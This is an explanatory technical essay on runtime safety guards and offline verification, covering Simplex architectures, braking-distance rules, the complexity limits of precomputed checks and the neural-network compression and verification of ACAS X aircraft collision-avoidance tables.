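# Offline verification and cheap runtime safety checks in deployed AI

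## Background: guards, fallbacks and the cost of checking

Offline verification is safety analysis that engineers do before deploying a system. Much of it is too slow to repeat each time the system acts, so engineers often do the slow analysis once and save a small product of it, such as a table, a formula, a set of rules or a trained classifier, for use while the system runs. A *guard* uses this product to check each action or output that the system proposes, and can block or replace it. When the guard blocks, a *fallback* takes over. The fallback may be a single action such as braking, a simple controller or, for a chatbot, a refusal. The *offline phase* covers all the analysis, proof, training and testing before deployment. *Runtime* is the period after deployment, when the system acts and each check has to finish in time.

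### Propose, check, fall back

Control engineers call the general arrangement *runtime assurance*. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), opens with a case from May 2016. A student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness over Arizona in a turn of nearly 9 g, and within ten seconds the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, then less than two years in service, detected the coming impact, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

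In that case the untrusted part of the system was a person, but the structure would have been the same with a neural network. A primary controller proposes a control input, and a backup controller supplies a safe one. A monitor observes the aircraft's state and the proposed input, and decision logic selects which of the two inputs reaches the aircraft. The monitor and the decision logic together make up the guard. Mathematically, the guard is a function that takes the current state and the proposed input and returns an actual input, which should stay as close to the proposed one as safety allows.

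None of this depends on how the primary controller works internally. That is the main appeal for AI, because engineers can swap in a newer or larger model without redoing the safety proof, and the proof gets no harder as the model grows. Hobbs and colleagues warn that although a guard adds confidence, engineers still need some confidence in the primary controller itself.

A guard that works by switching from one controller to another is called a *Simplex architecture*. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its first purpose was to let engineers test new controllers on safety-critical systems and update control software while it ran. Lui Sha, a computer scientist who helped develop it, illustrates the idea in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008) with two sorting programs: a fast one that is too complicated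 to verify, and a bubble sort, which is slow but verified. A small verified wrapper lets the fast program move items around in the list but not add, delete or change them. When the fast program finishes, the wrapper goes through the list once to check that it is in order. If it isn't, or if a timer runs out first, the bubble sort does the job, so the output is always correct regardless of what did the fast sorting.

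This works because checking a sorted list is much easier than sorting one. Control problems are rarely so easy to check, since there may be no way to tell whether a given steering command is the right one. Sha proposes an easier check, which is whether the command would leave the system in a state from which the fallback could still recover. If so, the guard accepts the command, even though it may not be the right one. The Boeing 777, for example, has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the envelope that the older laws can stabilise.

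Sha attaches three conditions. Faults in the complex component must not be able to corrupt the simple one, the simple one must run on time, and it must still work under every fault the designers have assumed possible. None of these holds automatically. For instance, a guard that shares memory with the program it guards may fail the first.

Guards can also reduce performance. As Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) point out in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, the primary controller's freedom under Simplex depends on how tightly engineers have certified the region from which the fallback can recover. If they certify too small a region, the guard blocks actions that would have been safe, which is called *conservatism*. This can defeat the guard's purpose if it leads users to turn the guard off. During development of the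 F-16 system, one pilot thought that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. The designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions", which makes sense because the system can't prevent collisions when it is off.

The same arrangement has since spread to language models that act through software tools. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes guards that block, rewrite or escalate an agent's proposed action, such as sending an email or moving money, before the agent carries it out. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), a language model proposes a call, such as a refund, and a separate program allows it only if a formal policy permits it. If the call is denied, the model can correct it or the program can repair it. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a runtime Simplex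 layer for vehicles and robots that contain large models, partly because formal verification scales badly when applied directly to those models.

### The braking car

A simple running example is a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v and can brake at a constant rate b. Braking to a stop takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car needs v²/(2b) metres. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) and 8 m/s², it stops in 2.5 seconds and 25 metres.

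The *safe set* contains the states from which some course of action still avoids failure, under the stated assumptions. For the car, a state is a distance d and a speed v, and the safe set is every pair with d ≥ v²/(2b). The safe set excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit the wall yet but inevitably will.

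Suppose the guard runs every tenth of a second. It calculates where the primary controller's command would put the car by the next check, and compares the remaining distance with the stopping distance at the new speed. Suppose also that the car is travelling at 20 m/s with 27.5 metres to go. If the command is to hold that speed, 25.5 metres will remain and the car will need 25 to stop, so the guard passes the command. If the command is to accelerate at 3 m/s², the car will be travelling at 20.3 m/s with 25.49 metres left and will need 25.76 to stop. The guard blocks that command and brakes, and the car stops with 2.5 metres to spare.

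Every command the guard passes leaves the car inside the safe set, and full braking keeps it there. The guard is therefore *sound*, meaning it never passes an unsafe command as long as its assumptions hold. At runtime, each check takes a few multiplications and one comparison.

A fuller analysis would simulate many futures at each step, such as a pedestrian stepping out, the car ahead braking or the tyres gripping less than expected, with several possible responses to each. It would cover far more than a check on one distance, but it would also take far more computation. An intermediate option is to simulate only the fallback from the current state and check whether it ends somewhere safe. The F-16 system does this by projecting a single fixed manoeuvre and comparing it with stored terrain data. For a car approaching a wall, the formula v²/(2b) gives the stopping distance directly, so the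 simulation doesn't need to be run.

Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) compared the computing time of online and precomputed guards on a simulated spacecraft, averaged over 100 simulations, in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*. Among guards that switch to a fallback, simulating the fallback online took 11.31 times as long as testing a precomputed safe set. Other guards looked for the safe input nearest to the proposed one, using a condition of the kind supplied by control barrier functions (functions of the state that limit which actions are allowed). The online version of these guards took 13.33 times as long as testing the precomputed safe set, and the precomputed version took 3.25 times as long. The online guards simulated only five seconds ahead, in coarse steps, and simulating further ahead would presumably have widened the gap.

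Online simulation also has advantages, though. A safe set may be impossible to precompute for a system with many dimensions, and a change in the system invalidates it. With a simulation, engineers may only need to change a parameter.

### Computing cost and deadlines

When people call full analysis at every step "too expensive", they may mean that it uses too much computing in total or that it can't return an answer before the decision is due. Spending more money helps much less with the deadline than with the total, because some steps of an analysis have to wait for others no matter how many machines are running.

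How quickly a car must react depends on its speed. In *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network*, Weng and Yun (2026) explain that a delay of L seconds between sensing and acting adds vL to the stopping distance of a car travelling at speed v. At 20 m/s, a tenth of a second adds 2 metres and half a second adds 10. They also had neural networks drive in a simulated city with added delay. With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the cars completed at least 91% of their routes. At 200 milliseconds, they completed between none and about 8%, and collided in at least 83% of runs. These figures rest on twelve runs per configuration, and the networks also issued commands less often at the longer delays, so the delay may not be the only cause. Still, a sharp drop in performance somewhere past 100 milliseconds is consistent with what engineers aim for. *COLA* (2023) gives the expected reaction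 time of an automated vehicle as typically under 150 milliseconds, against 700 to 1,500 for a human driver.

Some timing limits in real driving software are even tighter. *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Yano and Azumi, 2026) describes a configuration of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in which perception runs on a 100-millisecond timer, control runs on a 30-millisecond timer, and localisation has a 20-millisecond deadline. Running times vary with the scene and the processor's other work, so nobody can rule out an occasional missed deadline. The fallback for a missed deadline is an emergency stop, with copies of the necessary software on a second computer.

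Whether a guard meets its deadline depends on its worst-case running time, which can be bad even when the average is good. In *Safety Enforcement for the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, De Niza, Andersson and Moreno used a guard to keep a small drone inside a virtual fence. The guard called a general-purpose logic solver at runtime. Caching sped the solver up, but they never obtained a guaranteed upper limit on its running time. So they reserved part of each time budget for a second piece of verified code, which runs just before the deadline and commands the drone to hover. This code kept the drone inside the fence when the solver took too long.

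A precomputed check avoids much of this trouble, since a lookup or a short formula takes nearly the same time whatever the state. *A Verification Framework for Certifying Learning-Based Safety-Critical Aviation Systems* (Baheri, Ren and colleagues, 2022) describes a design that bounds everywhere an aircraft might be over the next 5 to 20 seconds. Calculating these bounds in flight would be too slow, so the design calculates them beforehand for ranges of speed and acceleration and stores the results in tables.

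### When the offline work pays for itself

Total cost can be put in one line. Let C be the cost of the offline phase, c_guard the cost of one cheap check, and c_full the cost of one full analysis at runtime. After N decisions the precomputed design has cost C + N × c_guard and the other has cost N × c_full. The two are equal at the *break-even point*:

N = C / (c_full − c_guard)

For example, suppose the offline phase takes 360,000 seconds of computing (100 hours), a full analysis takes 0.5 seconds and a quick check takes 0.001 seconds. Then N is 360,000 / 0.499, or about 721,000 decisions. A car that makes ten decisions per second reaches that number in 20 hours of driving. A thousand cars sharing the same offline result reach it together in a little over a minute.

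The comparison makes the full analysis look better than it is, because the break-even point accounts only for the amount of computing and ignores delay. Each analysis takes half a second, so one processor cannot complete ten per second. Five processors could, but every answer would still arrive half a second after the question, when the car was 10 metres further on.

It also assumes that the offline result stays valid. Every such result belongs to certain *operating conditions*, the ranges of speed, load, input, user and environment for which engineers established it. A new primary controller need not disturb them, but worn brakes, a heavier load or a wet road can. If engineers have to repeat the offline phase k times, at a cost of C_r each time, the precomputed design costs

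C + k × C_r + N × c_guard

Suppose that each repetition takes as much computing as the first run, and that a change forces a repetition every ten hours. In ten hours a single car makes 360,000 decisions and saves 360,000 × 0.499, or about 180,000, seconds of computing. The next repetition takes 360,000 seconds, about twice what the car has saved, so the deficit grows for as long as the car drives. With these numbers, conditions would have to stay the same for at least 20 hours at a time for the design to save computing overall.

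Engineers might build the precomputed check even if it uses more computation than it saves, because they need a guard that finishes in time. If each decision is due within 0.1 seconds, an analysis that takes 0.5 seconds is too slow, and the only options are the precomputed check, a cruder check or no check.

### Proofs and measured error rates

The offline phase can produce either a proof that the guard is sound under stated assumptions or an error rate measured on a sample.

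The braking rule is of the first kind, and Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) extend it to moving traffic in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. A car follows another at speed v, and the car in front is doing v_f. The follower takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a in the meantime, and then brakes at b or harder. The car in front brakes at no more than b_f. The smallest safe gap is

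vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2b_f)

or zero if that is negative. The first two terms are the distance covered before the follower responds, the third is its braking distance from the speed it has reached by then, and the last is the distance the front car covers while stopping. With a response time of 0.1 seconds, the accelerations used above and a stationary obstacle, the gap is 27.8 metres, which is why the guard refused to let the car accelerate at 27.5. If the car in front is also moving at 20 m/s and can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the gap shrinks to 2.8 metres.

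The guarantee holds only if the front car brakes no harder than the assumed limit. If it can brake at 10 m/s², the safe gap is 7.8 metres, and a follower that has kept 2.8 metres may hit it even though the proof is valid. Assuming a higher limit makes the proof apply to more real situations, but it also makes the follower drive more cautiously. At the extreme, the follower has to assume that every car ahead could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think that regulators should set these values, which seems right, since they can't be derived from a proof.

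Measurement doesn't require such a model of how cars brake, but it does require data, and a very large amount of it for rare disasters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a target of one fatality per billion hours of driving. At 30 miles per hour, testing for a billion hours means driving 30 billion miles, and the test would have to be repeated after any change to the planning software. Even a billion hours without a fatality would not reliably show that the system meets the target. They prove that a system that fails with probability p per hour has at least a 13.5% chance of getting through 1/p hours without a failure. For small p, the chance is about 37%.

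The case against measurement is much weaker when errors are common enough to count. For example, if a trained classifier that screens a chatbot's outputs catches all of 3,000 independently drawn harmful examples, its developers can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about one in a thousand. This bound applies only to examples drawn in the same way, so it doesn't hold for a user who deliberately searches for harmful outputs that the classifier misses.

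Most real guards rely on both kinds of evidence. The braking rule gets its distance measurements from sensors, and no one has proved that a camera detects every pedestrian. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues validate sensing statistically, on roughly 100,000 hours of recorded driving, and rely on redundant sensor systems to reach their target. For the drone's fence, the guard likewise depended on six cameras to locate the drone.

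## What advance computation can and cannot save

The break-even formula assumes that the offline phase produces a result small enough to store and quick to use. The braking car meets this assumption because its analysis reduces to v²/(2b). Other analyses may not reduce to anything so compact, however much time engineers spend on them beforehand.

### Computing or compiling

*The Compilation of Decision Models* (Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz, 2013) compares two ways of building a machine that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision. Suppose the machine must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack, using m yes/no observations. Each answer has a weight, which is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability if the patient is having a heart attack to its probability if not. If the observations are independent given the patient's true condition, the machine can add the weights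 and treat the patient when the total passes a threshold.

*Computing* means doing this addition when the patient arrives. *Compiling* means choosing n of the observations, working out the decision for every combination of answers in advance, and storing the decisions in a table. The machine then only has to look up an entry, but the table has 2^n entries, so every extra observation doubles the memory needed.

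A designer can keep the table small by leaving out observations, but this makes the decisions worse. Heckerman and colleagues calculated how much worse for several hypothetical patterns of evidence. When a few observations were very informative, a table over about 16 observations (65,536 entries) lost less than 1% of the decisions' expected value. When most observations were weak, keeping the loss to 1% took about 50 observations, which requires a table of 2^50 bits, or roughly 140 terabytes.

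In this example, though, the table is unnecessary. The weights and the threshold fit in a short list and give the right decision for every input, so the 2^n size comes only from the table format. The question for a guard is therefore whether a hard analysis always has some compact form, even if that form is not a table.

### Compilability

Cadoli, Donini and colleagues (2011), in *Space Efficiency of Propositional Knowledge Representation Formalisms*, make this precise by defining *compilability*. Each problem has a fixed part x, which engineers know in advance, and a varying part y, which arrives at runtime. For a guard, x describes the system and the safety rule, and y is the current state. The offline phase can take any amount of time to turn x into a stored object f(x), but the size of f(x) must be at most polynomial in the size of x, such as its square or cube. Without this limit, the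 definition would be useless, because f(x) could be a table of all the answers. The problem is compilable to polynomial time if some fast method always gets the right answer from f(x) and y. (The full definition also lets f depend on the length of y.)

For some problems, work done offline leaves little to do at runtime. *Parameter Compilation* (Chen, 2015) gives the example of answering many questions about whether two points in the same network are connected. A program can label every point offline with the number of its connected piece, then answer each question at runtime by comparing two labels.

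Some problems remain hard even after advance computation. In *Compilability of Abduction*, Liberatore and Schaerf study diagnosis, where general knowledge such as "if the battery is down, the car will not start" is available long before the failure to be diagnosed. They prove that deciding whether an observation has any explanation stays in the same class of difficulty even after unlimited preprocessing of the general knowledge.

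A problem's difficulty does not by itself prove that a stored object must sometimes be large, because hard problems can have short answers. Liberatore (2011), in *On Polynomial Sized MDP Succinct Policies*, gives the example of the halting problem, which asks whether a given program ever stops. No algorithm solves it in general, yet each answer is a single bit. Proving that the object must sometimes be large takes a separate argument, which Liberatore gives in the form of a betting game.

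The game starts with a random logical formula over n yes/no variables. The player bets on whether any assignment of values makes the formula true, and one assignment is then drawn at random. A bet on "unsatisfiable" always pays 2. A bet on "satisfiable" pays 2^(n+1) if the drawn assignment makes the formula true and 1 if it doesn't. With ten variables, the larger prize is 2,048, and a satisfiable formula gives at least a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning it. Betting "satisfiable" is therefore worth at least 2.999 on average if the formula is satisfiable and exactly 1 if it isn't, so it is the best bet exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

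The rules of this game depend only on n, so they are short. But a stored strategy that always bets correctly would determine whether each formula the game can produce over n variables is satisfiable. Satisfiability is one of the hardest problems in *NP*, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable evidence. If a compact, fast strategy always existed, the *polynomial hierarchy*, a series of apparently harder and harder classes built on NP, would collapse to its second level. According to Cadoli and colleagues, most specialists consider a collapse very unlikely.

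### Model checking with everything fixed but the state

*Model checking* means deciding whether a system can violate a rule about its behaviour over time, such as "the car never hits the obstacle". A system described by n yes/no variables has up to 2^n states, so a short description can lead to an enormous search. Model checking such systems is *PSPACE-hard*, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

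Engineers who want to check many rules on one system may want to preprocess the system, while those who settle the rules before designing the system may want to preprocess the rules. In *On the size of data structures used in symbolic model checking*, Ferrara, Liberatore and Schaerf (2010) prove that checking whether the system obeys a rule stays PSPACE-hard in both cases, as long as the stored result has polynomial size. It is still PSPACE-hard when the system and the rule are both fixed and only the starting state varies, even for rules that use no notion of time beyond "eventually".

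A guard has to determine whether the system could eventually fail from its current state with the fallback in control. Engineers know the system and the rule months ahead, and only the state is new at runtime.

For some systems, no stored description of the dangerous states can be exact, quick to consult and polynomial in size all at once. Ferrara and colleagues prove this for binary decision diagrams of every type and variable order. Many model checkers store sets of states in these branching diagrams. They extend the proof to every representation whose lookup problem lies in the polynomial hierarchy, including lookups much harder than a guard could normally perform. Even a guard that could solve NP problems instantly at runtime would sometimes need a stored object that grows faster than any polynomial.

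These results assume that the hierarchy does not collapse, and some such assumption is unavoidable. If every PSPACE problem had a polynomial-time solution, a compact stored object would always exist, so proving the results without such an assumption would also prove that some PSPACE problems have no polynomial-time solution.

### How guards get around the limit

The limit describes how the worst case grows as systems get larger, so it implies little about a particular system with two or three variables. A table for the braking car with 100 speeds and 100 distances has only 10,000 entries. Six variables at the same resolution would need a trillion entries, but larger systems may have some structure that designers can exploit, like the weights that add up in the heart-attack example. Even an object of polynomial size can be impractical, since one of size n⁵ has 10^15 parts when there are n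 = 1,000 variables.

The limit applies to exact answers, which a guard doesn't need. A guard that blocks everything is sound and takes no storage. A more useful guard can store a simple region inside the true safe set and block any action that would leave that region. This guard is still sound, but it may block some safe actions.

*Knowledge Compilation and Theory Approximation* (Kautz and Selman, 1996) develops a version of this idea for logic. The method compiles a set of statements that is too complicated to reason about quickly into two simpler sets. Both consist of Horn clauses, which are roughly rules of the form "if A and B, then C" and allow reasoning in linear time. One set is weaker than the original, so whatever follows from it also follows from the original. The other is stronger, so whatever doesn't follow from it doesn't follow from the original either. A program can therefore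 get a certain "yes" from a quick test on the first set or a certain "no" from a quick test on the second. If it gets neither, it can answer "don't know" or fall back on slow reasoning.

A guard with no time for slow reasoning can treat "don't know" as "unsafe" and use the fallback. How often this happens depends on how closely the approximations fit. Finding the best approximations is intractable, so the offline phase still takes a lot of computation. But Kautz and Selman's algorithms improve the approximations step by step and leave usable ones whenever they stop. More offline computation can therefore make the guard less conservative.

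### Finding evidence and checking it

A guard can also need little computation because it only checks an answer that something else has found. Finding an assignment that satisfies a formula with n Boolean variables may require searching through 2^n candidates, but checking a proposed assignment only requires substituting the values. Sha's wrapper for the untrusted sorting program relied on a similar difference between the work needed to produce an answer and to check it.

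Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Control*, apply it to self-driving cars. The main controller must submit evidence with each proposed action, and the guard only checks that evidence. They call the evidence a certificate, but it concerns a single moment, whereas certificates in control theory prove something about a system's behaviour in general.

Their main example is driving through snow with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser beams. A guard that treated every nearby reflection as an obstacle would brake for snowflakes. One that ignored scattered reflections might miss a motorcycle, and one with a sophisticated snow filter would be hard to verify. Jackson and colleagues therefore leave the filtering to the main controller, which discards the points it classifies as snow and passes the rest to the guard. The sensor digitally signs the points so that the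 controller can't add fake ones.

Each remaining point shows that a laser beam reached it without hitting anything on the way. The guard checks that every point is at least the stopping distance away, that the points span the lane, and that the gaps between them are small enough. If all three hold, nothing both taller and wider than the permitted gaps can be within the stopping distance. If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and discards its points, the missing points leave a hole, and the guard rejects the evidence.

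Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale car, with confetti for snow and plastic cables for branches. The guard accepted good evidence despite the confetti and rejected evidence from which the cables had been filtered out. The guard was 32 lines of code, which they proved correct by hand, while the controller's side took 2,162 lines including libraries. This was a small demonstration, and the guard assumed that the car was always at top speed. It also can't tell a paper bag from a rock, and it could miss a tall pole narrower than the permitted gap.

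The offline work in this design is to choose the form of the evidence and prove that it implies safety. The main controller still has to search for evidence at runtime, so the design reduces verification work more than runtime computation. It also makes controllers harder to swap than in Simplex, because a new controller has to produce evidence in the right form. A neural network that goes straight from camera images to steering commands may be unable to produce any. A faulty controller can't make the guard unsound, but if it fails to produce good evidence, the guard will block safe actions. Jackson and colleagues accept this, but admit that it is a problem when the intervention is itself risky, such as sudden braking on a motorway.

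Checking an answer is also not always much easier than finding it. Jackson and colleagues use the example of deciding whether two networks have the same structure. A program that answers "yes" can show how the points match up, but confirming a "no" seems to require trying every possible matching, unless a probabilistic check is good enough. Safety claims are often negative in this way, such as the claim that no sequence of events leads to a crash. The theorem of Ferrara and colleagues applies here too, because problems whose "yes" answers have short evidence that a computer can check quickly form the class NP, which is part of the polynomial hierarchy. For some systems, then, even a compact stored object combined with short evidence for each state would not be enough to recognise every safe state.

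### Reusing a solution after the problem changes

In *The Complexity of Modified Instances*, Liberatore shows that a small change to a system can make the old analysis useless. One example is a planning problem with a shortcut, a single action that achieves the whole goal but works only while some condition holds. The best plan is to take the shortcut. If that one condition turns out to be false, the old plan is worthless, and deciding whether the remaining actions can reach the goal is NP-complete, as it would have been without an earlier plan. Liberatore proves similar results for satisfiability and for a standard problem on networks.

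Storing more than the old plan helps if engineers can limit what might change, because they can then prepare a table with a plan for every combination of changes. With 100 yes/no conditions, of which at most two can change, the table needs 5,051 entries. If up to ten can change, it needs more than 17 trillion. If any number of them can change, no stored object of polynomial size makes replanning fast in every case, unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

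These are again worst cases, and some changes are easy to handle. When a car's brakes wear, engineers only have to put a smaller b into v²/(2b). Checking whether an old plan still works is also quick, taking linear time in Liberatore's planning problem, so it makes sense to try that before searching for a new one. Practical repair methods depend on changes that leave most of the old analysis intact. Engineers who expect repairs to take little work have to show that this holds for their own system. In the formula for total work, C + k × C_r + N × c_guard, the work of redoing the offline analysis after a change, C_r, may be no smaller than C.

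## Decision tables and their compression: aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn of an impending mid-air collision and choose a manoeuvre to avoid it. Each system looks up its advice in a table that engineers calculated in advance. ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, tells pilots to climb, descend or level off. ACAS Xu, for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, US regulators have accepted ACAS Xa, Europe approved it in March 2025, and it is replacing the older TCAS II as airlines renew their avionics.

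The crew and air traffic control act as the primary controller, and ACAS X is a guard that also selects the fallback. It usually outputs "clear of conflict", which leaves the crew free to fly as planned.

TCAS does its analysis in flight. It projects both aircraft forward at constant velocity, assumes the pilot will respond after five seconds, and applies a large set of if-then rules (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). Changing one rule can affect the collision risk and the number of alerts in ways that are hard to predict. Needless alerts also increased as traffic grew. ACAS X replaces the rules with a table of numbers, so engineers can change its behaviour by loading a new table.

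### Solving every encounter in advance

The offline phase models an encounter as a *Markov decision process*, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and a probability T(s′ | s, a) that this action leads to state s′. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019) built two open-source imitations of ACAS X systems, VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS, because some of the originals were still unpublished at the time. They describe them in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*.

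A state in VerticalCAS has five parts: the intruder's relative altitude (65 possible values), the vertical speed of each aircraft (39 values each), the seconds left until the aircraft lose horizontal separation (41 values) and the previous advisory (9 values). Together these make about 36 million states. Using the countdown in place of the full horizontal geometry keeps the number of states manageable. The rewards penalise near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, as well as alerts, reversals and other unwanted behaviour.

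The aim is to calculate a score Q(s, a) for every action in every state. All scores start at zero, and a program repeatedly applies the *Bellman update*:

Q(s, a) ← R(s, a) + γ × Σ T(s′ | s, a) × max Q(s′, a′)

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and the maximum over all actions a′ available in s′. The discount factor γ gives later rewards slightly less weight. So the score of an action is its immediate reward plus the average value of the states it may lead to, assuming the system acts as well as possible from then on.

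For example, suppose a near-collision scores −1,000, an alert scores −1, and γ is 1. One second before the aircraft lose horizontal separation, doing nothing leads to a near-collision with probability 0.5, so it scores −500. Telling the pilot to climb reduces the probability to 0.25, so it scores −1 − 250 = −251. If descending is no better than doing nothing, climbing is the best action and the state's value is −251. The program then uses this value to score the states that lead to it. Working backwards from the end of the countdown like this is called *dynamic programming*, and it took a few minutes for VerticalCAS.

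Katz and colleagues describe two regions of the resulting policy in which the best action is no advisory, even though the aircraft are on course to collide. In one, the intruder is so close that neither climbing nor descending would help. In the other, the aircraft are at nearly the same altitude but still some way apart, and it is better to wait until it becomes clear which will end up higher.

The table is not sound in the way the braking rule is, because it maximises an average and so can allow a small risk of collision in return for fewer alerts. Julian and Kochenderfer therefore had to assume narrower limits on the aircraft's movements when they later tried to prove that a collision was impossible.

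### Using the table in flight

Sensors can't measure an aircraft's state exactly, so the tracking software in ACAS X produces a set of possible states, each with a weight b(s) for how likely it is. Once per second, the system looks up the scores for each possible state, interpolating between table entries, and chooses the action with the highest weighted average, Σ b(s) × Q(s, a). Some descriptions use costs instead of scores, and the system then chooses the action with the lowest cost. In an example from the Flight Safety Foundation, ACAS X selected levelling off because it had the lowest cost, 0.1.

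Before choosing, the system can adjust the scores for factors the offline model left out, for example by penalising descent near the ground. If both aircraft carry the system, one chooses first and sends the other a message such as "do not climb". The second aircraft then applies a large penalty to every climb.

The scores are also needed when there are several intruders, because the table covers only one at a time. ACAS X finds each action's worst score across the intruders and takes the action whose worst score is highest. Suppose turning left scores −9 against one intruder and −1 against another, while turning right scores −4 and −3. Turning left is better against the second intruder, but the system turns right because its worst score is −4 rather than −9. If the table stored only the best action for each intruder, the system could not make this comparison.

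### Replacing the table with neural networks

VerticalCAS stores nine scores for each of its 36 million states, which takes 1.22 GB. The tables for real systems are larger. *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Lopez and colleagues) reports that dynamic programming produced hundreds of gigabytes for ACAS Xu's turn advisories. Removing states where the scores varied smoothly made the table 180 times smaller, but it still took more than 2 GB. Avionics computers have far less memory than ordinary ones. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent flight management computer has 512 MB.

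Julian and colleagues trained a neural network to reproduce the table's scores. The network replaced 600 million table entries with about 600,000 parameters, which took up only 2.4 MB. The usual training method, which minimises the squared error of each score, worked badly because the best two actions often have nearly equal scores, and a small error can swap them. When the table advised a turn, a network trained this way gave the same advice only 72–74% of the time.

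They therefore used an *asymmetric loss*, which penalises errors more heavily if they could change the choice of action. In Julian and Kochenderfer's version, e is the network's score minus the table's, and N is the number of actions:

- If the network scores the best action too low, the penalty is 40 × (N − 1) × (e² + |e|).
- If it scores any other action too high, the penalty is 40 × (e² + |e|).
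- All other errors cost e².

Suppose the table scores climbing at −2.0 and descending at −2.1, and the network swaps the two scores. Each error is only 0.1, so the ordinary squared errors add up to 0.02. The total would be the same if both errors had gone the other way, although climbing would then still be ahead. With nine actions, the asymmetric loss for the swap is 35.2 for climbing and 4.4 for descending. In the earlier work by Julian and colleagues, a loss of this kind raised agreement on turns to 90–94%.

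For VerticalCAS, nine small networks reduced the storage from 1.22 GB to 103 KB and gave the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time. Part of the reduction came from leaving out the intruder's vertical speed, because Julian and Kochenderfer planned to study only intruders in level flight.

An average like 94.9% can hide a much lower match rate in the states that matter most, because most states in such tables need no advisory. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) tested five of a widely used set of 45 ACAS Xu networks. They matched the table in 92–99% of the states where it gave "clear of conflict", but in only 57–70% of the states where it advised a turn, far below the 90–94% that Julian and colleagues reported for their single, larger network.

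A network can disagree with the table without causing a collision. Julian and colleagues simulated 1.5 million encounters and found that their network had a slightly lower risk of near-collision than the table (1.27 against 1.55 per 10,000) and also gave fewer alerts. They suggest this was because the network varied smoothly between states, while the table used the nearest stored entry. The encounters concentrated on near misses, so the reduction in alerts may not carry over to ordinary traffic.

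Simulations cover a finite number of encounters, so Julian and Kochenderfer also looked for a proof. They divided the states of VerticalCAS into 653,600 cells and used a verification tool to find every advisory the networks could give in each cell. They then followed every movement these advisories allowed, second by second. If the intruder flew level and the pilot's acceleration stayed within 5 ft/s² of the expected value, no near-collision was possible. When they allowed a pilot delay of three seconds, the proof failed because the networks could keep reversing their advice while the pilot was still following the old advice. A rule against second reversals fixed this. For HorizontalCAS, the proof covered one pair of speeds, 200 ft/s for the aircraft and 185 ft/s for the intruder, and early attempts with equal speeds failed.

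### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, aimed to cover the full range of speeds. They tested the set of 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, so their results don't apply directly to any system in service. They made the task as easy as possible for the networks by assuming that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory exactly and at once, both aircraft kept a constant speed, and the intruder flew in a straight line.

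Bak and Tran's method relies on rounding a network's inputs to a fixed grid before running it, which Jia and Rinard (2021) had proposed in *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*. The network then has a finite number of possible inputs, so a program can verify it by trying them all. This works for any size or type of network, as long as it has few input variables. Jia and Rinard used the method to check single decisions, and Bak and Tran extended it to whole encounters.

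The number of possible encounters is enormous, so Bak and Tran started from the collisions and worked backwards. First they divided all collision states into 1,267,200 small sets, according to the aircraft's positions, speeds and headings, the last advisory and whether the aircraft were at the same altitude throughout. For each set, the program then did the following:

1. It calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier, given the last advisory.
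2. It ran the networks on every rounded state in that region and kept the states in which they would really have given that advisory.
3. It repeated both steps from the states that remained.

If the search runs out of states, that collision can't happen. If it reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, it has found a path from a normal start to a collision. The program then replays this path without rounding. If the original networks avoid the collision, the program repeats the search with finer rounding. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original one.

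It usually found a real collision in less than a minute. In one case, the aircraft was flying at 114 ft/s and an intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100 ft/s. The aircraft was already clear of the intruder's path, but the networks turned it back into the path. In another, the intruder flew at only 390 ft/s, and the advice switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near-collision. At that moment the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but opposite ends of the network's input range.

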